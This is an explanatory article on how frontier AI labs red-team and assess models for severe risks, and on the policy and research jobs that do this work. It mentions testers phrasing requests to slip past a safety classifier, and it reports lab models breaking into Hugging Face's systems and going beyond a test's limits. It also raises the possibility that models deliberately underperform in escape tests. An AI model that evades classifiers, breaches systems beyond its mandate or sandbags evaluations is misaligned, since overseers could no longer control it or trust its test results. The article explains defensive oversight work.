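# AI policy and governance roles in red-team and risk-assessment work at frontier AI labs

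## What do red teaming, risk assessment and governance mean at an AI lab?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people to work out how a new model could contribute to serious harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and to advise on whether to release it. Scientists and engineers probe the model and measure what it can do. Policy, legal and risk management staff help write the company's rules, document its judgement about each model, and deal with governments.

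Red teaming at an AI lab means testing a model or product as an adversary would, to find harmful abilities or weak protections. Risk assessment is the larger job of choosing which harms to worry about, collecting evidence on each one (some of it from red teaming) and judging how likely and how bad the harm is. Governance covers the rules and bodies a company uses to turn that judgement into a decision, and the ways outsiders can check it.

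The large labs publish their rules for severe risks in documents generally called frontier safety frameworks, though each lab has its own name for its document. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual structure as a set of nested if-then commitments, under which the company must put certain protections in place if tests show that a model has crossed a defined level of ability.

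### One example, from first worry to release

Suppose a lab has just trained a model, and its biologists worry that the model could help a novice make a known pathogen. The case and its numbers are invented, but labs have described the steps in public.

The team begins with a threat model, a written account of who could cause the harm, by what route, and where the AI model would help them. In this case the person has taken a few university biology courses, works alone and has nobody to ask. The team thinks the model would help most when an experiment fails and the novice cannot see why. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a real project that also began with threat models. Experts set out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. Causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information combined,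 so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that the model could help someone do it.

Next, specialists red-team the model. Half a dozen biologists spend some weeks trying to get dangerous help from it. They use a helpful-only version, which answers every request, because refusals would hide what the model knows. They produce transcripts and an informed opinion, which is useful but hard to base a decision on. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the US standards agency, OpenAI conceded that red teaming alone does not quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Expert red teaming aims for breadth over depth, and OpenAI treats the findings as "seeds" for more thorough tests.

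Those more thorough tests are evaluations, which are repeatable, scored tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The lab turns the biologists' transcripts into a bank of questions with marked answers, which it can run again on every later model. It also runs a trial in which 60 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, 30 with only the internet and 30 with the internet and the model. Three people in the first group succeed, and nine in the second. The difference in success rates, 20 percentage points, is the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 40 points, so the model's true effect may be anywhere from negligible to very large.

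OpenAI ran a study of this kind on GPT-4, with biology experts and students as participants. It reported at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive.

Measured uplift depends a good deal on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework's baseline for biology is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which excludes recent chatbots. If the control group had last year's chatbot, its members would probably do better and the new model's measured uplift would shrink, even though a novice with the new model would be just as capable.

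The lab now compares its result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the lab says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, and a model reaches the second if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The trial cannot show whether the invented model has reached that level. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. In this example, the invented lab does the same.

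The company then adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests and installs classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It also watches accounts for suspicious patterns, limits who can use the model for advanced biology, and tightens protection of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Testers then do a second round of red teaming on the protected product. They find a way to phrase requests that gets past the classifier, and engineers block it, though nobody assumes it was the only one. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and the company decides whether to accept it when deciding on release.

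When the lab releases the model, it publishes a system card, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. It may also write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. A system card can list test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusions, but a safety case must state a claim, here that the model as sold does not materially raise the chance of a novice making a pathogen. It must also show which evidence supports each step of the argument, so critics can identify any step that fails.

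It is uncertain how close the labs are to doing this well. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

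### Ability, safeguards and security

People often confuse three questions about a model: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the software around it is secure. This is partly because "red teaming" has been used for all three. The *Issue Brief* on red teaming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined the practice in October 2023 as a search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", and OpenAI used the same definition in its 2024 letter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for stress-testing specific safeguards. It uses "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which specialists judge how much a helpful-only model could help a novice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stays closer to the cybersecurity sense, in which the red team attacks an organisation's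 technological systems to find vulnerabilities. Readers therefore learn little from a lab's statement that it red-teamed a model unless they know which version the testers had and what they were attacking.

One answer can also be reassuring while another is not. If the model in the example knew nothing useful about pathogens, its weak refusals would hardly matter for this threat. If it knew a great deal and the classifiers were excellent, the company might reasonably sell access to it, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Even well-guarded weights would not help if the ordinary chat window gave dangerous advice about pathogens to anyone who asked.

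Testers need different conditions to measure a model's abilities than to check its safeguards. They measure abilities with the safeguards switched off and try hard to get the model's best performance. OpenAI still treats a one-time result as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may draw out more ability after release. To check whether the safeguards hold, testers need the product as customers will use it.

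Security testing examines the software and infrastructure around the model, and it requires people who know how intruders work. OpenAI reports that specialists from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, looked for security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. Such a flaw can harm users even when the model has no dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI has divided its documentation roughly along these lines since April 2025. Capabilities Reports cover whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports cover how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. According to OpenAI's announcement of the arrangement, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate chapter on information security.

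The division has become harder to maintain as models have learned to attack software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt the closed environments in which it trains models, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. Such an exercise tests both the models' hacking ability and the security of the environments. A failure to escape could mean that the environments are secure or that the models did not try their best.

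### Why policy staff take part

A larger version of the trial that had three successes in one group and nine in the other would narrow the interval, but it would not show whether a 20-point rise in novices' success is tolerable. That depends on things the lab's biologists can't measure, such as how many people would ever try. It also depends on how the lab weighs preventing misuse against helping legitimate research, because a classifier strict enough to stop novices will also turn away some vaccine researchers. OpenAI made a similar point about its own GPT-4 study, saying it was "not yet clear" what increase in access to information would mean a significantly greater biological risk.

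Someone still has to choose a level of acceptable risk and defend it in writing. OpenAI's definition of severe risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A scientist can supply the evidence for such a document, but deciding where to set the threshold and when to reconsider it is policy work.

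A lab also has to decide whom to tell about its findings. Anthropic considered the details of its 2023 biology findings too sensitive to publish and briefed government and other labs instead. In the invented case, the lab might announce that it treated the model as over the threshold but keep the question bank secret, because the questions themselves would guide an attacker. If something goes wrong after release, the lab also has to work out whether it must report the event, to which authority and by what deadline. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* largely because a California statute and the European Union's AI rules require such documents.

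Policy staff also have a role at the start, when a team decides what to test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions but, in AI, has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. The paper calls for involving managers, lawyers and risk staff from the moment someone proposes a system, with policy experts looking for regulatory conflicts while engineers look for weaknesses in the model. When Microsoft first examined GPT-4 in late 2022, it already had people from law and policy in its group of more than 20 specialists, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

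It is less clear whether involving policy staff widens the range of risks that red teams test for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that red teaming tends to focus narrowly on risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance, or have already caused public controversy. Policy staff are well placed to notice a neglected harm, but they also know best what regulators will ask for, and a team that listens only to their advice about regulators will test only for compliance.

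### History: 2022 to 2024

The labs have since revised much of what follows. The name "red team" comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted a version in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace the idea from there through Cold War simulations to computer security. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In August 2022 it began recruiting for GPT-4, and 41 specialists in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education eventually took part.

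In July 2023, Anthropic described a six-month biology project in which it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who worked on a model without the usual monitoring. They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but more often in some. Anthropic judged the danger "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that it might become real within two to three years without countermeasures. It also reported that changes to training reduced harmful outputs and that classifier-based filters could make misuse harder. The company published no uplift figures and left a measured comparison with search engines to later work, so outsiders had to take its judgement largely on trust.

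METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot to that September, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks from low to critical and barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind followed in early 2024 with a framework it called exploratory. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to a minimum viable product. He said they were often vague and thinly justified, and useful only if companies kept revising them.

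Leading developers made the frameworks a shared commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and revision has continued since. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

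## Which jobs exist at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and where do they sit?

Labs divide the work in the invented pathogen case among several departments, and job titles differ between companies. Job postings are the most detailed public evidence of who does what. They list duties, required background and often the salary.

A job posting shows what a lab asks for, but not what the person hired can do. A lab can advertise for someone to "shape" decisions without giving that person any power to delay a release. Postings also go out of date quickly, and many are available only as copies on job boards after the lab has stopped taking applications.

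### Anthropic

The Frontier Red Team is Anthropic's main group for finding out what its models can do, and its work goes well beyond red teaming. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described how the team divided its work in February 2025. Small sub-teams covered autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each did its own threat modelling, designed and ran large-scale evaluations for the abilities it had identified as dangerous, and tried to predict when those abilities would emerge. Engineers built closed environments for running the tests safely and software for getting the best possible performance out of a model.

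Much of this testing served the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. According to Anthropic's now-closed posting for a *Research Team Lead, Frontier Red Team*, a research arm designed the policy's evaluations and mitigation strategies, and a production arm scaled them up and ran them. Together they determined a model's AI Safety Level, Anthropic's grade for how dangerous a model is and how much protection it needs. So one team wrote the tests, ran them and had a large say in the verdict. This lets the people who know a test's weaknesses interpret its result, but any independent check has to come from elsewhere. The research lead would manage five to ten people. Anthropic wanted someone who had run a top technical team and dealt with senior policy figures and the national security community, and listed a PhD only as nice to have.

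By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards defence. In its postings from that year, Anthropic says the team focuses on self-improving, highly autonomous systems, and that its goal is understanding what AI systems can do and "building the defenses that matter". The advertised duties of a cyber researcher on the team include building tools that find and repair software vulnerabilities, detect malware and harden networks, and measuring how well models attack. According to the surviving copy of another advertisement, which a job board reworded, the *Lead, Frontier Red Team* is in charge of the company's whole "defensive cybersecurity vision". The salary is $485,000 to $690,000, and the lead should expect to travel to Washington.

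Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* role covers the whole process from identifying a risk to advising on it. The scientist studies harms from integrating AI into the economy and society, more than sudden catastrophes. In the first sample project Anthropic lists, the scientist would build and study a business that an AI runs by itself, then use Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its model Claude, to check whether such businesses already exist. The team has already tried a version of the experiment in Project Vend, in which Claude managed a small automated store in the company's office for about a month.

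Other sample projects are closer to red teaming in the usual sense. In one, the scientist tests how far someone could use a model without safeguards to control other people. In another, the scientist builds a benchmark of a model's national security capabilities. The outputs are research papers, demonstrations, dashboards and tools, some for colleagues and some for the public. Anthropic wants a fast experimenter who has created a research programme from scratch and can explain results to many kinds of people. It requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, does not ask for a policy background, and offers $320,000 to $850,000. The posting states that the scientist will "shape product, safeguards, and training decisions", but not what happens if the product team disagrees.

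A separate group of red teamers works in Safeguards, the department that protects Anthropic's products from abuse. The *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* attacks the finished product as a criminal might, looking for ways to manipulate accounts, commit payment fraud or exploit a new feature, and chaining several weaknesses together to reach a malicious goal. Anthropic asks for experience in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems) and skill with the standard hacking tools, so a biologist from the Frontier Red Team would probably not qualify, even though both jobs have "red team" in their title.

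Anthropic also employs investigators who look for misuse by customers. The job board with the cyber lead's posting lists two threat intelligence manager roles, each paying $375,000 to $455,000. One manager would run investigations into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and the other into fraud and attempts to copy the company's models. Their findings could correct a threat model based on guesses about who the attackers are.

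Anthropic has advertised for a National Security Policy Lead to work with government. Candidates need at least ten years' experience in the field and a top-secret clearance that is active or recently lapsed. The lead turns the company's threat-model research into policy proposals, supports work with government partners on testing models, and helps set Anthropic's own rules on national security risks. The lead also helps the United States and its allies to compete and to adopt AI for defence and intelligence, and works with product and sales staff.

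### OpenAI

OpenAI puts most of its risk work in Safety Systems, a department that builds evaluations and safeguards and takes part in release decisions. The best-known job there is Head of Preparedness, which OpenAI advertised in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for tracking AI abilities that could cause severe harm and getting protections ready in time.

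OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* describes the head as the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations. In the pathogen case, the head would be responsible for the account of the lone novice, the question bank and the classifier, and for making sure they fit together. If the threat model assumes that the novice needs help with failed experiments, the evaluation should test that kind of help and the classifier should recognise requests for it. The head also guides the interpretation of results, so they would have to explain what the inconclusive novice trial means for the release. They also revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appear.

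OpenAI asks for deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and for experience leading technical teams or large projects. Candidates should be comfortable making high-stakes judgements under uncertainty. Knowledge of biosecurity or cybersecurity is a bonus. The head leads a "small, high-impact team", so most of the people who must act on the team's findings report to other managers.

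OpenAI says the head of preparedness ensures that evaluation results "directly inform launch decisions", which leaves the decision with others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a more powerful role, in which the head would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on deployment. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations, under the oversight of a board committee.

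Researchers sit below the head. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* develops safeguards, builds evaluations and designs red-teaming exercises that test the company's defences end to end. The job pays $295,000 to $445,000. OpenAI looks for at least two years in AI safety, at least four in research engineering, and a PhD or other degree in computer science or a related field. Its *Researcher, Preparedness* identifies and tracks catastrophic risks for $310,000 to $460,000.

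Safety Systems also employs people who write rules for the models. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026) belongs to a team that sorts requests into categories and sets the criteria for judging whether a model handles them well. In the pathogen case, such a manager would have to specify which of a vaccine researcher's questions the model should answer. Unlike lobbying or legislative analysis, this policy work directly affects how OpenAI trains and tests the product.

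OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* (2026) role pays $162,000 to $240,000. The manager runs the safety review process before a launch, gathers input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff, and makes sure that someone monitors, reduces or resolves each risk.

OpenAI does some of its evaluation work outside Safety Systems. Its *Technical Program Manager, Frontier Evals* (2026) role is in the Research department and pays $207,000 to $230,000. The Frontier Evals team measures what the most capable models can do, where they fail and what that implies for further development and deployment. The programme manager helps design evaluations as well as managing the projects.

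OpenAI has staff who manage relations with outside testers, work it calls external assurance. Its *Technical Program Manager, Trustworthy AI* describes a job that involves finding third-party evaluators and academic partners, managing assessments for the company's main launches, and turning the findings into recommendations for product and policy. The salary is $270,000 to $340,000. Candidates need to understand AI evaluations and to have managed relationships with outside organisations, especially academic researchers. By November 2026 Lama Ahmad was OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI said in its 2025 account of external testing that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", but that protection is only partial while the company's own staff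 choose the assessors and manage the relationship.

OpenAI's lawyers work in another department. The *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* leads the company's compliance with the EU AI Act, the UK Online Safety Act and similar laws. OpenAI asks for more than ten years' experience, a licence or qualification to practise in California, and the ability to turn legal requirements into practical guidance for engineers. The *Counsel, AI Policy* analyses bills and proposed regulations from San Francisco or Washington. A more senior version, *Sr. Counsel, AI Policy / Regulation* (2025), paid $330,000.

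Producing the paperwork that regulators want takes other staff as well as lawyers. In its *Senior Legal Program Manager* posting, OpenAI sought someone with at least six years' experience to keep compliance records and coordinate its answers to audits, inquiries and investigations. OpenAI also has a governance, risk and compliance team in its Security department, according to its *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance* posting. That team assures customers, auditors and regulators that OpenAI's technology, people and products are secure. "Governance" in the team's name mostly refers to this assurance work, and the people who judge whether a model could help make a weapon work in Safety Systems.

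### Turnover in the preparedness post

At least three people have led OpenAI's preparedness work since the company announced the team in 2023. The first was Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left after about eight months. He announced in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, and he later moved to lead recruiting.

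OpenAI did not replace him for most of a year. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had distributed preparedness work across several teams and had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. One former employee, describing the period before this restructuring, told the newsletter that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

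OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced the search for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. "This will be a stressful job," he wrote in a post (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). On 4 February 2026 he named Dylan Scandinaro, whom he called "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role. Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025, and before that was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, according to his LinkedIn profile as cited in Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* describes his work at Anthropic as AI safety.

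Within six months the organisation around him had changed again. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both the research and safety teams would replace the outgoing head of safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

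Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overview of all the subjects. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but a head of safety has many other duties, and eight months earlier the company had thought the task needed its own leader. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved both hacking skill and a willingness to go outside the limits of a test, so a cybersecurity lead working alone might have seen only half of the problem.

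OpenAI's statement did not mention a Head of Preparedness, so it is unclear whether Scandinaro still holds the title or whether the title still exists.

Other people with related jobs left around the same time, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), which relayed the Financial Times. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned by early October. He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). Departures mean that the people who must apply a threshold are often not the ones who set it, which makes a written record of the reasons for it more important, though they do not prove that the work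 got worse.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has placed its comparable team among its researchers. In August 2024, its safety researchers described a Frontier Safety team that worked on the company's framework and built and ran tests for dangerous capabilities. The team was part of a larger AI safety and alignment organisation led by the computer scientist Anca Dragan. That description is more than two years old, and both other labs have rearranged their teams in less time. Pay and reporting lines at Anthropic and OpenAI are also a poor guide to Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger company with its own legal and policy departments.

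### The same work under different titles

The jobs are grouped by function to make the two labs with detailed postings easier to compare. Salaries are annual, and OpenAI offers equity on top of its listed figures.

| Function | Job | Where it sits | Main output | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and testing | Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team | Anthropic, Policy | Experiments, evaluations, demonstrations | $320,000–850,000 |
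| Threat modelling and testing | Researcher, Preparedness | OpenAI, Safety Systems | Tracking of catastrophic risks | $310,000–460,000 |
| Testing of products | Staff Red Team Specialist | Anthropic, Safeguards | Simulated attacks, automated tests | $275,000–355,000 |
| Evaluation management | Technical Program Manager, Frontier Evals | OpenAI, Research | Evaluation projects | $207,000–230,000 |
| Framework and strategy | Head of Preparedness | OpenAI, Safety Systems | Revised framework, reading of test results | $555,000 |
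| Safety review | Program Manager, Safety | OpenAI, Safety Systems | Combined input from all departments | $162,000–240,000 |
| Liaison with outsiders | Technical Program Manager, Trustworthy AI | OpenAI, Trustworthy AI | Third-party assessments, recommendations | $270,000–340,000 |
| Regulation | Sr. Counsel, AI Policy / Regulation | OpenAI, Legal | Legal analysis | $330,000 |

Threat modelling rarely has its own job title. At both labs, it is part of a researcher's work, alongside designing the tests. A researcher who has imagined the attack knows best what to test for, but one who misses a route in the threat model may miss it again in the evaluation. Anthropic's threat investigators and OpenAI's outside assessors might catch such gaps.

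Few of the job titles include the word "writer" or "editor" either. OpenAI says preparedness results should inform safety cases, and Anthropic expects its scientists to produce research for outside readers, but neither the Head of Preparedness posting nor the Emerging Risks posting mentions a system card. The people who run the tests seem to contribute to such reports as one duty among many, so a candidate who writes well about technical evidence would be useful in most of these jobs.

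At OpenAI the highest salary for the manager of the safety review is well below the lowest for a preparedness researcher. The gap probably reflects what other companies would pay a machine-learning researcher, and is weak evidence of who has more authority. The manager who assembles the review can notice problems that a researcher working on one test may never see, such as a department that has not answered or two teams that have each assumed the other was handling a risk.

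The required backgrounds differ in a similar way. The testing jobs require people who can program and run experiments, and the product red team wants people with experience breaking into computer systems. National security policy and law are the areas where the labs ask for ten or more years of experience. Someone with a policy degree and no technical training would find the most openings in model policy, programme management and government relations, but would still need to understand arguments about what an evaluation measures.

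### A red team in the policy department

Anthropic puts its Frontier Red Team under Policy, while OpenAI puts comparable researchers in Safety Systems. Anthropic's choice makes sense if the team's main audience is outside the company. Anthropic says on its research blog that the team studies what frontier models mean for national security and hopes to be useful to policymakers, civil society and other researchers. If a tester finds that a model can attack a network, the colleague who briefs officials also works in Policy and can ask how sure the tester is, which makes policy proposals more likely to rest on what models actually do.

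Distance from the product may also help. A red team inside a product department has a manager who wants to launch on time, and bad results make that manager's job harder. OpenAI is quite open about the time pressure in its Head of Preparedness posting, where it asks for evaluations that work "across rapid product cycles" and a leader who can deliver on tight timelines. A head of policy has less reason to want a model released by a particular week.

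But the policy department also wants to persuade governments, and in its job postings the Frontier Red Team asks for "compelling demonstrations" that inform policymakers and the public. A model's week of failed attempts to break into a network doesn't make a compelling demonstration the way a successful break-in does. The cyber lead's duties include shutting down "low-impact research or research communication", and a reassuring result could easily look low-impact. Outsiders who disagree with Anthropic's views on regulation may suspect that the company chose its evidence to support those views.

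The team's published work gives some reason to doubt that this has happened. In 2025 the team entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions for humans and reported that the model often finished in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. A team interested only in alarming people would have left out the second finding. Still, outsiders can't tell how many results a company has chosen not to publish.

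The other drawback is distance from the people who train the models. Red teamers need early access to new models, versions without safeguards, and engineers who will act on what they find. Heaton described the team in 2025 as "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations", which would help it get all three. The 2026 postings place the team only in Policy, though they mention cooperation with Safeguards and other teams. Anthropic may have moved the team, or whoever wrote the postings may have shortened the description.

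Placing these roles in the research department would solve the access problem but bring back the conflict of interest in another form, since researchers want to train the next model as much as product managers want to sell it. OpenAI's reported decision to put one executive over both research and safety involves the same trade-off, because that executive can stop a training run when a test goes badly but is also responsible for making the training succeed.

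According to Anthropic's job postings, the Frontier Red Team both tells governments what to expect from AI and decides whether particular models are safe to release. A policy department seems a good place for the first job but a weaker one for the second, which depends on getting inconvenient results to the people who control training and launch.

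## How does a team get from a feared harm to a written risk judgement?

Most of the jobs described so far contribute to one process, which starts with a feared harm and ends with a few sentences in a public report. The pathogen example showed the order of the steps. Each step has its own authors and paperwork, and a lab repeats several steps as training continues.

### Choosing the harm and describing the attack

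A lab has to decide which harms are worth assessing. To do this, OpenAI draws on its own research and on academics, industry bodies and governments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

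OpenAI can't test all of these equally well. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It says nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting, because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. Its weapons safeguards therefore focus mainly on biological and chemical weapons, and it gives priority to biological tests because the harm could be greater.

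Subject specialists then write the threat model. At Anthropic they work in the Frontier Red Team, and at OpenAI they are the preparedness researchers. The most useful part of the threat model is the bottleneck, the step at which most attackers would fail. Anthropic studies long tasks that demand knowledge and skill, often fail and have many bottlenecks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards.

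The lone novice's main obstacle in the pathogen example was the failed experiment. A well-funded group that wants a new weapon has people who can run experiments, but it may not be able to recruit one of the few scientists who could design the weapon. Testers would therefore look for a model's ability to troubleshoot in the novice's case and its original scientific judgement in the group's. Anthropic has a separate threshold for each case.

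### Setting the thresholds

A lab writes its thresholds into its frontier safety framework before it tests a particular model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, senior executives and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, security, compliance and legal can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The company promises to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

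The table lists OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks and weapons beside the other two labs' thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table uses those from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Level | Harm | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tier 1 | Cyber | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives material technical help to attacks that use known methods |
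| OpenAI tier 2 | Cyber | Removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI tier 3 | Cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind cyber uplift 1 | Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
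| OpenAI tier 1 | Weapons | Gives minimal advantage over search engines, or minor help to experts |
| OpenAI tier 2 | Weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI tier 3 | Weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons, and deploy them, with potential for catastrophic damage |
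| Anthropic CB-2 | Weapons | Substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A model could cross one lab's threshold without crossing another's, even though the levels look similar. OpenAI's tier 2 for weapons concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also covers deploying it and requires the potential for catastrophe. OpenAI would place a model in tier 3 if it could run laboratory equipment and make a regulated pathogen by itself, even one known for a century. Making a known pathogen would not be enough to reach CB-2, which covers only new weapons. Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause it, so testing the model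 alone could not settle whether it has reached a level.

Some tiers within a single framework are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI's examples of tier 1 for weapons include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures, while its examples of tier 2 include "accurate and successful troubleshooting". In the pathogen case, the assessor would have to decide how common a failure is and how reliably the model solves it, and the framework gives no figure for either.

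### Building stand-in tests

Labs can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers build a test set of proxies, which are safer tasks that require some of the same abilities. They also write a marking scheme and set a warning level in advance, which is the score that would cause concern.

Anthropic used three automated proxies to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological weapons. The first was a pair of long virology tasks in which the model had to plan how to acquire a pathogen from beginning to end. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The second was a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, on which the model scored 0.58 and experts averaged 0.221. In the third, the model had to design pieces of DNA that could be assembled into a virus and would get past DNA manufacturers' screening. It met all five marking criteria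 for one pathogen out of ten, and would have to meet them for all ten to reach even Anthropic's lower level of concern.

Anthropic doubts that the DNA test measures much. The automated grader can reject designs that might work and pass others that would never produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test but still reported the result.

Small differences between scores deserve similar caution. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they are a poor basis for ranking models.

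For OpenAI, a poor result on a proxy can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good result doesn't establish that it has. A model that can't answer questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through growing one, but one that answers them very well might still give poor guidance because it can't see the novice's bench or tell which mistake they made.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

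A poor test result can rule out a dangerous capability only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. Engineers therefore try different prompts, give the model more time to reason and connect it to tools such as web search. The written result should record these conditions along with the score, because a score obtained without tools is weak evidence of what the model can do when customers use it with them.

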